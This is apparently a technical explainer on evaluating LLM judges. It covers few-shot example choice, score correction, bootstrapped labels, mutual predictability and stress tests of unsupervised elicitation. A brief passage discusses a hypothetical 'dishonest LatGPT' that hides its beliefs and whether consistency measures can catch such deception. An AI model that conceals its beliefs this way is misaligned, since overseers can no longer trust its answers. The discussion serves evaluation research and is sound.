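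The interaction is the self-answer's effect under the fault-finding prompt minus its effect under the neutral one. For the mean it is −0.7 − (−0.3) = −0.4, so the self-answer lowers scores more when the judge is already looking for faults. For rho it is −0.05 − 0.08 = −0.13, because the self-answer improves the neutral judge's ranking of answers but worsens the fault-finding judge's. A researcher who had tested the self-answer only with the neutral prompt would have adopted it and might then have added the fault-finding instruction, which helped slightly on its own, ending up with the worst of the four prompts.

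With 100 answers, an interaction of −0.13 could be noise. To check, the researcher can draw questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample has as many questions as the original. They keep all the answers and all four sets of grades for each question drawn, then recalculate the interaction on the whole sample. If they do this 1,000 times and the result is negative in nearly every sample, the interaction is probably real.

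The researcher should also look separately at the answers that disagree with the judge's own. Suppose 30 of the 100 do, and people give them the same mean grade as the other 70. Without the self-answer, the neutral judge gives both groups a mean of 3.6. With it, the mean for the 30 falls to 2.6 and the mean for the 70 stays the same, so the 30 account for the entire drop in the neutral mean. Rho could still rise if the judge became better at ordering the answers within each group, even though answers would now lose a full point on average for disagreeing with the judge.

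## Choosing few-shot examples graded by people

A judge model that reads its own answer before grading compares the candidate answer with its own. Few-shot examples graded by people give it a standard from outside the model. The truth-seeking project's judge used three such examples, and the choice of examples can affect the grades as much as the wording of the rubric.

### What an example can teach

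Suppose people have graded three replies to "Is Copernicus right?" on how well they follow the evidence (an invented illustration):

| Reply | Words | Grade | What it fixes on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perhaps. His system fits past observations, and its predictions should decide. But even good predictions might not prove that the Earth moves." | 22 | 5 | A short, uncertain reply can earn the top grade. |
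| "Yes. The planetary tables agree with him." | 7 | 3 | Citing evidence without asking what else could explain it earns the middle grade. |
| Four confident paragraphs that quote Aristotle, the Psalms and the Pope, and conclude that the Earth stands still | 600 | 1 | Length, learning and confidence earn nothing by themselves. |

The examples show the judge the output format, though a plain instruction could do that too. They also show how good a reply must be to earn each score. The rubric reserves a 5 for replies that weigh their sources and state what would change their conclusion, but it doesn't specify how much weighing is enough. The first reply shows that a couple of sentences can be enough.

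Examples can also clarify what the rubric's words mean. A judge might think that the third reply "weighs its sources" because it quotes three of them, but the grade of 1 shows that it doesn't. Finally, the examples show how answers rank against each other. Here a 22-word reply gets a higher grade than a 600-word one, so the judge has a precedent for replies that are both short and well reasoned.

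Models may not use all of this information. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice tasks. When they replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, performance barely fell. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format.

Wrong labels in the examples may matter more for grading than for simple classification. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative learned what those words mean in training, so it loses little if an example has the wrong label. A judge model can't have learned in training where one group of researchers draws the line between a 3 and a 4, so it would have to learn that from the examples. A researcher can test whether it does by shuffling the grades among the examples. If the judge's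 scores correlate with people's grades as well as before, the judge has learned only the format and the range of scores from the examples.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It cites research in which common safety judges missed many harmful answers when they had to take a user's profile into account. In another study it cites, the best judges did better without instructions or a rubric. But it also cites a test of four judges in which some adapted to a simple change in the definition of safety.

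### Rescaling and reordering

Researchers can also use human grades without putting them in the prompt, by correcting the judge's scores afterwards. The simplest correction stretches and shifts every score s:

s′ = a·s + b

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, applies a correction of this form to the log-odds of a probability. If a is positive, it can't change the order of any two answers, because

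s′ᵢ − s′ⱼ = a(sᵢ − sⱼ)

has the same sign as sᵢ − sⱼ. Spearman's rho depends only on order, so it stays exactly the same. The correction can make a lenient judge stricter, but if the judge ranks a fluent piece of parroting above an original argument, it will still do so afterwards.

More elaborate corrections can reorder answers, but only based on features that the researcher thought to measure. Li adds features of each item, such as its topic, and Maia Polo and colleagues add features of the answer, such as its length.

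Examples in the prompt affect how the judge reads each answer, so they can change the order in ways nobody specified. The change can be for the better or for the worse, as these invented scores for five answers show:

| Answer | Words | People | Judge, no examples | Same scores, corrected | Judge, varied examples | Judge, three long examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
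| B | 400 | 4 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| C | 150 | 3 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| D | 600 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| E | 300 | 1 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Spearman's rho with people | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

The correction here, s′ = 2.5s − 7.5, reduces the average gap with the human grades from 1.52 points to 1.0 but leaves rho at 0.5. Varied examples, like the three replies about Copernicus, raise rho to 0.9.

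The last column shows what can go wrong if the researcher picks the three best answers from the pilot to show the judge what excellence looks like. In this case, all three are long and confident, and people gave them a 5, a 5 and a 4. Each deserved its grade, but the examples fit the rule "long, confident answers score high" just as well as they fit the rubric, and length is much easier to detect than good reasoning. The examples don't include a short answer with a high grade or a long answer with a low one, so nothing in them contradicts the rule. The judge in the last column has learned the rule completely and ranks the five answers by word count.

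People's favourite answers may well be long, so a researcher could easily choose examples in which the long answers have high grades and the short ones have low grades. Maia Polo and colleagues compared six judge models with people on two datasets and found that every judge marked longer answers down relative to the human grades. The simplest protection is to include a long answer with a low grade and a short one with a high grade.

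### Evidence for and against examples

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues added three example judgments to their pairwise prompt, one where the first answer won, one where the second won, and one tie. This raised GPT-4's consistency, the share of pairs on which it gave the same verdict after the answers swapped places, from 65.0% to 77.5%. They still kept the prompt without examples as their default, because a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, the examples might introduce new biases, and the longer prompt made each call four times as expensive.

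Lail and Markham tested a cheaper method in 2026. They showed GPT-5.4 one or two answers to other questions, each with a score out of 10, before it scored the four answers to a RewardBench 2 question. They varied whether each example answer was good or bad, and whether its question was in the same category as the one being graded.

| Reference in the prompt | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, average of eight |
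|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one sample, every kind of reference helped by 0.7 to 2.1 points, which is no more than the baseline's margin of error of 2.1 points. With eight samples, these gains disappeared. Adding a bad reference to a prompt that already had a criterion suited to the question didn't help either. Accuracy was 82.6% with the reference and 83.6% without it.

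Lail and Markham think a reference steadies the judge's scoring, which averaging already does. Ties could be part of the explanation. The judge saw the same reference for all four answers to a question, so if the reference only made the judge equally stricter on all four, the same answer would still come top. But if it led the judge to use more of the scale, it could have broken some of the ties that counted as errors, though averaging breaks most of those anyway.

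Only Maia Polo and colleagues directly compared few-shot examples with statistical correction. They used the same human-graded answers, up to 80, either as examples in GPT-4o mini's prompt or to fit a correction. The examples improved slightly on the raw scores, but the correction did much better. This was a side experiment with one judge and one random split of the data.

The measures also favoured the correction. The researchers measured accuracy, how closely the predicted probabilities matched how often people gave each grade, and cross-entropy, which penalises a judge for assigning a low probability to the grade that people chose. All three can improve when a correction fixes a scale that is too lenient. The version they tested used no features of the answers, so it left the order of the judge's underlying scores unchanged. It therefore could not have improved rank correlation on those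 scores, and the examples would have done better on that measure if they had improved it even slightly.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity. One prompt had minimal instructions, another added detail and three examples, and the longest added scoring principles, a reasoning procedure and more examples. They measured agreement with people using Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance, as kappa does, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. From the shortest prompt to the longest, alpha for toxicity rose from 0.910 to 0.916 and then 0.941. For sentiment, it stayed between 0.963 and 0.964.

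People agreed with one another less about toxicity (0.68) than about sentiment (0.86), so longer prompts may help more on subjective qualities, which would make them useful for grading truth-seeking. But the instructions changed along with the examples, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff attribute most of the toxicity gain to reducing one error. On a scale from −3 to 3, the judges rated sentences as too toxic, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. The longer prompts reduced this error, but simply shifting the scores might also reduce it.

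In the same study, judges decided whether answers to hard exam questions matched an answer key. Accuracy was almost the same with the longest prompt as with the shortest, but the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell from 81.3% to 52.4%, so the longer prompt mainly made the judges stricter. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts where possible.

Research is more favourable to many-shot judging, which puts far more examples in the prompt. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) found that GPT-4o judged better with many examples than with few or none.

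| Study | Who graded the examples | Measure | Effect of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4 | Same verdict after swapping the answers | Clear gain |
| Lail and Markham | GPT-5.4 | Picking the best of four answers | Small gain that averaging removes |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | People | Accuracy and predicted probabilities | Slight gain, well behind correction |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | People | Agreement on a seven-point scale | Gain for toxicity, none for sentiment, with longer instructions |

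These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. A judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, and correcting where a judge places its scale improves agreement on exact grades without changing which of four answers it ranks first. Also, a judge model graded the examples in the first two studies, so those examples couldn't show GPT-4 or GPT-5.4 where human standards differed from its own.

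Examples also could improve sentiment ratings very little, because reasoning models already rated sentiment almost exactly as people did. Judge models probably have much less information about what a particular group of people means by "clears up the confusion", so examples can help more there.

The effect also depends on the judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested nine prompting strategies with four open-weight judge models in 27 languages. One strategy gave the judge a high-quality and a low-quality example. Across all tasks, the choice of strategy accounted for 1.2% of the variance in scores and the interaction between strategy and judge accounted for 5.6%, so changing the prompt could raise one judge's scores and lower another's.

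Most of the texts in that experiment were good human-written references, many of which scored near the top of the scale, so the strategies had little room to differ. In a separate comparison with human grades, the strategy with the highest average correlation (0.483) gave the judge the role of an evaluator and didn't use examples. A researcher who has found good examples for one judge should test them again before using them with another.

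### How many, and which grades

More examples can cover more of the scale and more kinds of mistake, but they also make every call more expensive and use up human-graded answers that could have gone into the test set. In Lail and Markham, adding a single reference raised the cost of eight samples from 5.0 to 5.6 times that of the basic judge. A researcher can try 0, 3, 6 and 12 examples on a development set (graded answers reserved for choosing between prompts) and stop when the judge's correlation with human grades no longer rises.

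Examples with different grades are safer than examples that are all good. In Lail and Markham's experiment, a bad reference did slightly better than a good one (73.8% against 72.4%), though the difference is too small to be sure of. They suggest that it is easier for a judge to tell an answer from a known bad one than to match it to a known good one.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found earlier, in *Calibrate Before Use*, that GPT-3 tended to repeat whichever label was most common in its examples. A judge model with the same bias would give too many 5s after seeing three of them.

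The researcher must also choose between clear cases and difficult ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff picked sentences on which the human raters agreed and whose average grade was close to a point on the scale. These examples show clearly what each point means, but the judge may have graded them correctly without help. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of judge models, describes a method called ALLURE that instead repeatedly adds cases the judge got badly wrong.

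When human grades are noisy, choosing the answers on which the judge and the panel disagree most also selects the panel's worst errors, because the panel may be the one that is wrong. This is a drawback of correcting the judge's actual mistakes, although that approach seems more efficient. Suppose a panel's grades have a standard deviation of 1 across answers and are as reliable as a NeurIPS committee's scores, so that error accounts for 42% of their variance. The error then has a standard deviation of √0.42, or about 0.65. If it follows a normal distribution, about 44% of the grades are more than half a point away from the average score that many such panels would give. More people should grade the answers with the largest disagreements before any of them goes into the prompt.

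When graders have good reasons to disagree about an answer, it makes a poor example if the prompt gives it a single grade. The researcher can leave it out or show the range of grades, for instance "3 or 4, depending on whether the reply had to settle what good predictions would prove". But if all the examples are clear cases, they don't help the judge model grade the borderline answers it is most likely to misgrade.

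### Topic, order and reasons

Matching the topic made no difference in Lail and Markham's experiment. With one sample, a good reference from the same category and a reference from another category both gave 72.4%. The benefit seems to have come from seeing any scored answer.

If the examples for conceptual questions all cover one topic, and every high-scoring one favours heliocentrism, the judge may also learn to reward that conclusion. Examples from several topics make this less likely. Including two replies that reach the same conclusion but get different grades works even better, because the conclusion can't account for the difference. For example, both replies might say that Copernicus is right, but the one that cites the planetary tables gets a higher grade than the one that says the Pope has changed his mind.

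Examples can also vary from question to question. In retrieval, a program searches a pool of graded answers for those most similar to the new case and adds them to the prompt. This could help if a question about consciousness needs different scrutiny from one about astronomy. Lail and Markham drew a new reference at random for each question, and the equal results for the two kinds of category give little reason to expect much from closer matching. But their categories, such as "factuality" and "safety", were very broad, so a search by topic might do better.

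Retrieval also makes scores harder to compare, because a 4 given after one set of examples may not mean the same as a 4 given after another. Fixed examples are therefore a better default for ranking models, as long as all the models answer the same questions.

The order of the examples can have a large effect. Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the same examples could move GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best results of the time, and that the model was more likely to output labels that appeared near the end of the prompt. Newer models may be less sensitive, but checking takes little compute. Three examples have only six possible orders, so a researcher who already averages six samples can use a different order for each one. If the scores vary much more between orders than between repeated samples with the same order, the order is affecting the scores.

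Written reasons can show the judge why an answer got its grade. The long reply about Copernicus got a 1, but the judge could attribute that grade to its length, its religious sources or its conclusion. A grader's note that it "quotes three authorities and never asks how they know" rules out most of those explanations. Graders should write their reasons while grading, because an explanation written later may not give the real reason for the grade.

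*Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* found that GPT-4o judged better when its many examples included reasons for the grades than when they didn't. A model wrote those reasons, so the result doesn't show how much human-written reasons would help. Lail and Markham's references had only a score, which may partly explain why they helped so little. Reasons lengthen the prompt, and the judge may copy their phrases without checking that they apply. A researcher can look for this by searching the judge's explanations for wording from the examples.

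### What three examples can support

Three examples are enough to show the format, illustrate grades 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, and correct one likely misunderstanding, such as a preference for length. The judge still has to infer what a 2 and a 4 look like. If the rubric covers clearing up confusion, following the evidence and original thought, and each example illustrates only one of these, the examples show just one grade for each quality, so the judge can't compare stronger and weaker answers on any of them.

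A mistaken grade also does more harm in a small set. If 44% of grades are more than half a point off, as in the earlier calculation, the chance that at least one of three is off by that much is 1 − 0.56³, or about 82%. Averaging grades from more people makes each example more reliable, and with only three examples, this takes little extra work.

Three examples can't show that the judge works. Three different grades have six possible orders, so a judge that ranked the answers at random would get the order right one time in six. Three examples are also too few to fit a correction with any confidence, since a and b would depend heavily on the error in each grade.

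The examples themselves must stay out of the test set, because the judge can simply copy the grades it has seen. Suppose a judge's scores correlate with human grades at 0.50 on new answers, but three of the 20 test answers are also in its prompt and it repeats their grades exactly. If scores and grades have the same mean and spread in both groups, the measured correlation is

(17 × 0.50 + 3 × 1) / 20 = 0.575

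With 200 test answers, the same mistake would raise it only to about 0.51, so the mistake matters most in small studies. Vaugrante and Hagendorff set aside 99 of 600 sentiment sentences and 79 of 600 toxicity sentences as possible examples, and tested the judges only on the rest.

Picking the examples that score best on the test answers inflates the result, just as picking the best of a dozen judges does, and there are far more sets of examples to pick from. A pool of 30 graded answers contains 4,060 possible sets of three, or 24,360 prompts if order counts. The researcher should choose the set on the development answers and then run the test once.

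That test should include the same judge without examples. The truth-seeking judge already had its three examples when it reached a correlation of 0.595, so we can't tell from that figure how much they contributed. If both versions grade the same answers, the researcher can compare their mean scores and their rank correlations with human grades. If the examples change only the mean, correcting the scores afterwards would have the same effect without lengthening the prompt.

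## Generating few-shot examples without human labels

A researcher can have a model generate few-shot examples instead of asking people to grade them. To bootstrap examples, the model produces answers or labels over repeated rounds, using each round's output as examples for the next. This makes it practical to fill a prompt with a hundred examples, but no person has checked any of them.

### Bootstrapping written answers

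The truth-seeking project uses a bootstrap for open-ended questions. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a procedure that needs only a list of N questions:

1. The model answers each question separately, with no examples.
2. A program picks one question, removes its answer, and puts the other N − 1 questions and their current answers into the prompt.
3. The model answers the chosen question again, and the new answer replaces the old one.
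4. The program moves on to another question and keeps going, usually for several rounds.

Suppose LatGPT gets three questions: whether Copernicus is right, whether the Earth spins once a day, and whether people on a moving Earth would feel it move. Its first answers are "no", "no" and "not necessarily". Putting the third answer in the prompt makes LatGPT less likely to argue that Copernicus is wrong because people don't feel the Earth move, so its answer to the first question may improve. But putting the two "no" answers in the prompt could instead change the third answer to "yes, they would", which would make all three answers consistent with each other but wrong.

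A researcher can make examples for a judge by replacing the questions with grading tasks. Each item is then a question and an answer, and the model writes the reasons and the grade. With 50 items and ten rounds, this takes 550 model calls, 500 of them with 49 graded answers in the prompt. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* lists a "bootstrap" only as a way for a model to generate answers, using auxiliary questions to support its reasoning.

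### Bootstrapping true-or-false labels

Some grading tasks need only a label, such as whether it is true that an answer follows the evidence. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested a bootstrap for such labels in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. The procedure for a base model, which has had only pretraining, has four steps:

1. The model labels a random batch of items without examples.
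2. A program draws eight of those items, four labelled true and four labelled false, and puts them into the prompt as examples.
3. The model labels a new batch with these examples in front of it.
4. The program draws up to 128 examples from the new batch, and the model uses them to label the test items.

The program can also remove contradictions between rounds. If two solutions to a maths problem give different numbers, they can't both be right, so the program keeps the label "true" only for the solution the model is most confident in and any others that give the same number.

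Other kinds of bootstrapping keep only examples that pass a test. DSPy, an open-source framework for building programs that call language models, can run a model on training questions and save an attempt as an example if it passes a metric chosen by the developer. If the metric compares the attempt with a known answer, somebody has to supply that answer.

*Reprompting* (Xu, Banburski-Fahey and Jojic, 2023) filters in a similar way. A model writes a worked solution to one of about 20 problems after reading solutions to five others, and the program rejects 99% of the solutions that end in a wrong answer. Across 20 reasoning tasks, accuracy was on average 9.4 percentage points higher with the surviving solutions as examples than with human-written ones. Conceptual questions have no known answers to filter by, so the bootstrap can only favour answers that fit with the model's other answers.

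### Mutual predictability

Mutual predictability, the project's measure of consistency, puts a number on that fit. For a set D of items xᵢ with labels yᵢ, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, define it as

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled items in D)

where p is the probability that a base model gives the label when the other labelled items are in its prompt. The sum is at most zero, and it is closer to zero when the labels are easier to predict from one another.

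Labelling everything "true" can also produce a high score, because a long run of identical labels is easy to continue. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method that Wen and colleagues propose, therefore subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

I(D) counts the contradictions, and α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to them. There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM runs a search that starts by randomly labeling a few items, typically eight. At each step it picks an item, assigns the label that is most probable given the other labels, repairs any contradictions this causes, and keeps the change if U rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, but does so less often as the search goes on.

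Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on ICM's labels, and these models were nearly as accurate as models trained on golden labels. They scored 77.0% versus 78.1% at checking maths solutions and 90.9% versus 92.0% on TruthfulQA. For choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, ICM's labels did better than those of individual human annotators (68.0% versus 65.5%).

The researchers also used ICM's labels as few-shot examples in prompts. These worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors, and the researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. That match is a drawback when the model is a judge, because people often add examples to correct a judge's misunderstanding of the rubric, and examples that reflect the same misunderstanding can't correct it.

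Wen and colleagues had ICM label which of two poems was better, when the hidden rule was that the better one mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the rule was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems. If a group of researchers means something unusual by "clears up the confusion", bootstrapping won't find that meaning either, but examples graded by people might show it.

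ICM also has practical problems. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, notes that ICM doesn't work with long inputs because many labelled items have to fit into one prompt. That rules out many philosophical essays. Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing the results with the official code. On the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled 256 items. The run took hours on four high-end chips, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes.

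### Is the bootstrap equivalent to a softmax?

ICM searches over labels, which makes it unsuitable for free-form text. The truth-seeking project's researchers use the bootstrap instead. They claim that it is equivalent to sampling from the softmax distribution over mutual predictability, which gives each set of answers D a probability proportional to exp(P(D)), where P(D) is the set's mutual predictability. More predictable sets therefore come up more often.

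The post gives no proof. It credits the bootstrap to a 2023 paper by Xu and others, most likely *Reprompting*, but Xu and colleagues describe their method as Gibbs sampling from a joint distribution. Gibbs sampling redraws one variable at a time, given the current values of all the others. If it runs long enough, each whole set of values comes up with a frequency that matches its joint probability.

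An invented example with two true-or-false labels shows that the two distributions differ. Suppose a model assigns the joint probabilities in the second column to the four possible pairs of labels.

| Pair of labels | Joint probability | First label given second | Second label given first | Product | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| False, false | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
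| True, false | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| False, true | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Dividing the product, exp(P(D)), by the total of 1.36 gives the softmax. Repeated resampling produces each consistent pair 40% of the time, compared with about 47% for the softmax. The softmax figure is higher because mutual predictability multiplies 0.8 by 0.8, which counts the link between the labels twice, while the joint probability of "true, true" is 0.5 × 0.8, which counts it once.

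Halving the mutual predictability before taking the softmax would make the two distributions match here. But if the labels were independent, the distributions would match without halving, so no single adjustment works in every case. The claimed equivalence therefore doesn't hold in general, although both procedures favour consistent sets.

The comparison with Gibbs sampling is only approximate, because a language model's predictions can change with the order of the examples and so may not fit any joint distribution. The program also has to redraw one label at a time. If it redrew both labels at once, each from the other's old value, all four pairs would eventually become equally likely and the preference for consistency would disappear.

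The larger problem for truth-seeking is that consistent labels can still be false. Suppose the labels are for "The Earth spins" and "The Earth goes round the Sun", so that "true, true" is correct. Both procedures produce "false, false" as often as "true, true". With real models, training usually makes one of these pairs more likely. LatGPT's church training might give "false, false", the church's answers, a probability of 0.7 and the other pairs 0.1 each. Resampling would then produce the church's answers 70% of the time, and the softmax 67%.

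*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) defends mutual predictability as a way to reward honest and informative answers over deceptive ones without golden labels. This could help with the dishonest LatGPT, which hides what it believes. It may not catch the mistakes of the merely honest LatGPT, because that model isn't deceiving anyone and its mistakes are consistent with one another.

### How much the labels matter

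Min, Lyu and colleagues had found that random labels in the examples barely hurt a model's performance on simple tasks. Shrivastava and colleagues checked how far random labels could explain ICM's success. They used Wen and colleagues' datasets and measured the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved:

share = (method − zero-shot) / (golden − zero-shot)

Zero-shot is the accuracy with no examples, and golden is the accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. If zero-shot were 50% and golden were 70%, a method that reached 65% would have recovered 75% of the gap.

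Examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap. On the helpfulness task, one example with a random label came within a percentage point of correctly labelled examples. The labels mattered more for maths, where accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but rose to about 68% with correct ones. When the task was to guess whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, examples with random labels were significantly worse than no examples.

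Bootstrapping with contradictions removed recovered 83–100% of the gap. For maths, it needed at least two rounds to make much difference, and further rounds or more examples added only one or two points. Choosing only the labels the model was most confident in was not much better than choosing at random.

The TruthfulQA result is less impressive than it looks, because the rule for removing contradictions relied on the true labels. If two answers to a question were both false, the model had to give them the same label, so an obviously false answer could determine the label of a harder one. Shrivastava and colleagues point out this leak but kept the rule so they could compare their results with Wen and colleagues'.

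So a prompt with bootstrapped examples can beat one with no examples even if the bootstrapped labels are little better than random. It is fairer to compare it with a prompt that has the same examples but shuffled labels. Shrivastava and colleagues also stress that their conditions were ideal: about as many true items as false ones, an objective answer to every question, and no feature that stood out more than the truth.

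### The project's results and its yardstick

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports that bootstrapping specifically reduced over-optimization for acceptability, with signs of further improvement over more rounds, but doesn't explain why. A model that has stated an awkward fact in one answer may be more likely to state it in the next, but evasiveness in early answers could just as easily carry over. The post also reports that more rounds made the bootstrapped model a better judge, as measured by how closely its scores correlated with LMArena Elo.

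LMArena converts its users' votes between chatbot answers into ratings on the scale of the Elo system, which chess players use. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that a user prefers model A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 200 to 76%.

User votes are a weak standard for truth-seeking. Voters choose the reply they like, usually without checking it, and people often like answers that are fluent or agree with them. Voters in 1543 might well have ranked the truth-seeking LatGPT last. Votes are especially awkward for assessing a method whose main benefit was less concern for acceptability, since some users will vote for the more acceptable reply.

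The ratings are also for whole models, not individual answers. A judge can rank ten models correctly while misgrading many of their answers, because the errors average out. A more capable model may also be both more consistent and more popular without either causing the other. The project's researchers report that question traits, response length and response style don't explain the correlation between mutual predictability and Elo, but they don't mention ruling out general capability.

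The researchers also compared types of judge model. Instead of writing grades, a judge in this measure predicts each of another model's answers from that model's other answers. The researchers then check whether models with more predictable answers have higher Elo ratings. Base models gave the strongest correlation, followed by reasoning models and then chat models, which have had instruction tuning. Larger base models did better than smaller ones, but larger reasoning and chat models did worse.

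The researchers' explanation is that pretraining and reasoning training both aim at truth, whereas instruction tuning aims at what people prefer. On this view, larger chat models use their extra capacity to store distractions such as response style. But pretraining rewards a model for predicting false text as well as true text, as LatGPT's history shows. A simpler explanation may be that base models learn to continue any writer's text, which is the skill this measure requires. The result therefore doesn't show that a base model would be better at applying a rubric.

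In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei ran ICM on 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments. All four base models generated labels that agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time, which was better than chat models did with or without human-labelled examples. But the human labels in Norm Bank are participants' opinions, which aren't necessarily correct. The method therefore recovered common opinion, which isn't enough for judging original thought.

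### Three stress tests

The truth-seeking post credits the bootstrap idea to Callum Canavan, Aditya Shrivastava and Fabien Roger, who then helped test where it fails. In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues published *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They removed the ideal conditions one at a time and tested bootstrapped prompts alongside several kinds of probe, which read a model's internal activity.

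| Challenge | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A feature more salient than truth | Choose the correct one of two maths solutions, after reading that a professor supports one of them, picked at random | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
| A feature more salient than truth | Decide whether political statements are factually correct | All but one type of method followed political leaning more closely than fact |
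| Unbalanced sets | Tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, after seeing 99% or 100% safe ones | No method that used these sets exceeded an AUC of 0.75 |
| Questions without an objective answer | Score maths solutions mixed with normative political claims | Methods were about as confident about politics as about maths |

How much accuracy fell in the maths test depended on the distraction. Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. This fits Canavan and colleagues' hypothesis that a method picks up whatever stands out most to the model. The political test is more worrying because its prompt explicitly asked about factual correctness. Bootstrapping did better on another dataset of online comments, where it was the only unsupervised method that clearly followed sexual explicitness,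 the requested feature, instead of toxicity.

Unbalanced sets didn't always hurt performance. When every maths solution in the training set was wrong, two kinds of probe did at least as well as with a balanced set, but they did significantly worse when every solution was right. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' own summary, notes that performance on the computer commands was already low with a balanced set, partly because features such as answer length misled the methods. The one method that reached an AUC of 0.87 had learned from a separate, easy task with correct labels, so the imbalance couldn't affect it.

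A bootstrap that draws equal numbers of true and false examples also has a problem with unbalanced sets. If only 5 of 100 answers show original thought and the program needs 32 different examples labeled "true", at least 27 of those labels must be wrong.

For the normative claims, the researchers wanted extreme scores for maths solutions and middling ones for political claims. They measured this as

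relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

where the two kinds of item have equal weight. The value is near 100% if only the maths scores vary, and 50% if both sets of scores have the same distribution. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUC of over 0.8 on the maths. If the two sets have the same average score, a value below 60% means that the variance of the political scores was at least two-thirds that of the maths scores. The bootstrapped prompts ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

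Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes, and mixing unsupervised training with correct labels from an easier task. Both sometimes helped, but not reliably. They concede that mixing maths with politics is unrealistic, and that some methods just learned to tell the two apart. The tests also used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. A newer judge that gives reasons before its grade might do better, but it would face all three challenges at once when grading for truth-seeking: fluency can stand out more than good reasoning, most answers may repeat common wisdom, and many of the questions have no agreed answer.

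### Checking bootstrapped examples

A researcher still needs some human grades to find out whether bootstrapped examples work. The researcher can run the judge on answers that people have graded, using no examples, the bootstrapped examples, and the same examples with their grades shuffled, as in the test of human-graded examples.

Repeating the bootstrap from different initial labels also helps. Wen and colleagues tried this with ICM on TruthfulQA and found only a moderate drop in accuracy when all the initial labels were wrong. If a judge's examples end up with very different grades, the result depends on the initial labels. Stable grades are a better sign, but a strong shared misconception would also produce them.

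Next, people should read a sample of the final examples, looking for patterns as well as individual mistakes. Errors that remain after many rounds probably have a common cause, such as a preference for long answers or for one political side. Comparing the grades with word counts will reveal a preference for length. To test for political bias, the researcher can write pairs of equally well-reasoned answers with opposite conclusions and see whether the judge consistently grades one side higher. The test should also include a few questions on which informed people disagree, to check that the judge doesn't give confident grades to answers just for taking a side.

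If the examples fail these checks, the researcher can keep a few human-graded examples in the prompt that the program never regenerates. In the two-label case, fixing the first label at its true value would make the second true 80% of the time, up from 50%. The fixed examples have to be right, though, because a mistake in one would pull the other labels towards the false set just as strongly.

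## Testing the judge for bias and inconsistency

A judge model can respond to features that have little to do with an answer's quality, such as its length or whether it comes first, no matter what examples the prompt contains. To test for this, researchers usually change one feature, keep everything else the same, and check whether the grade changes.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran a broad set of such tests in October 2026, using material from CALM, an older benchmark of judge biases. Their pairwise judges included two models from CALM's original tests (GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 2024 version of GPT-4o) and five models from 2026, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Every pair had a better and a worse answer, so the results show which faults have shrunk and which still lead judges to choose the worse answer.

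### Repeating the call

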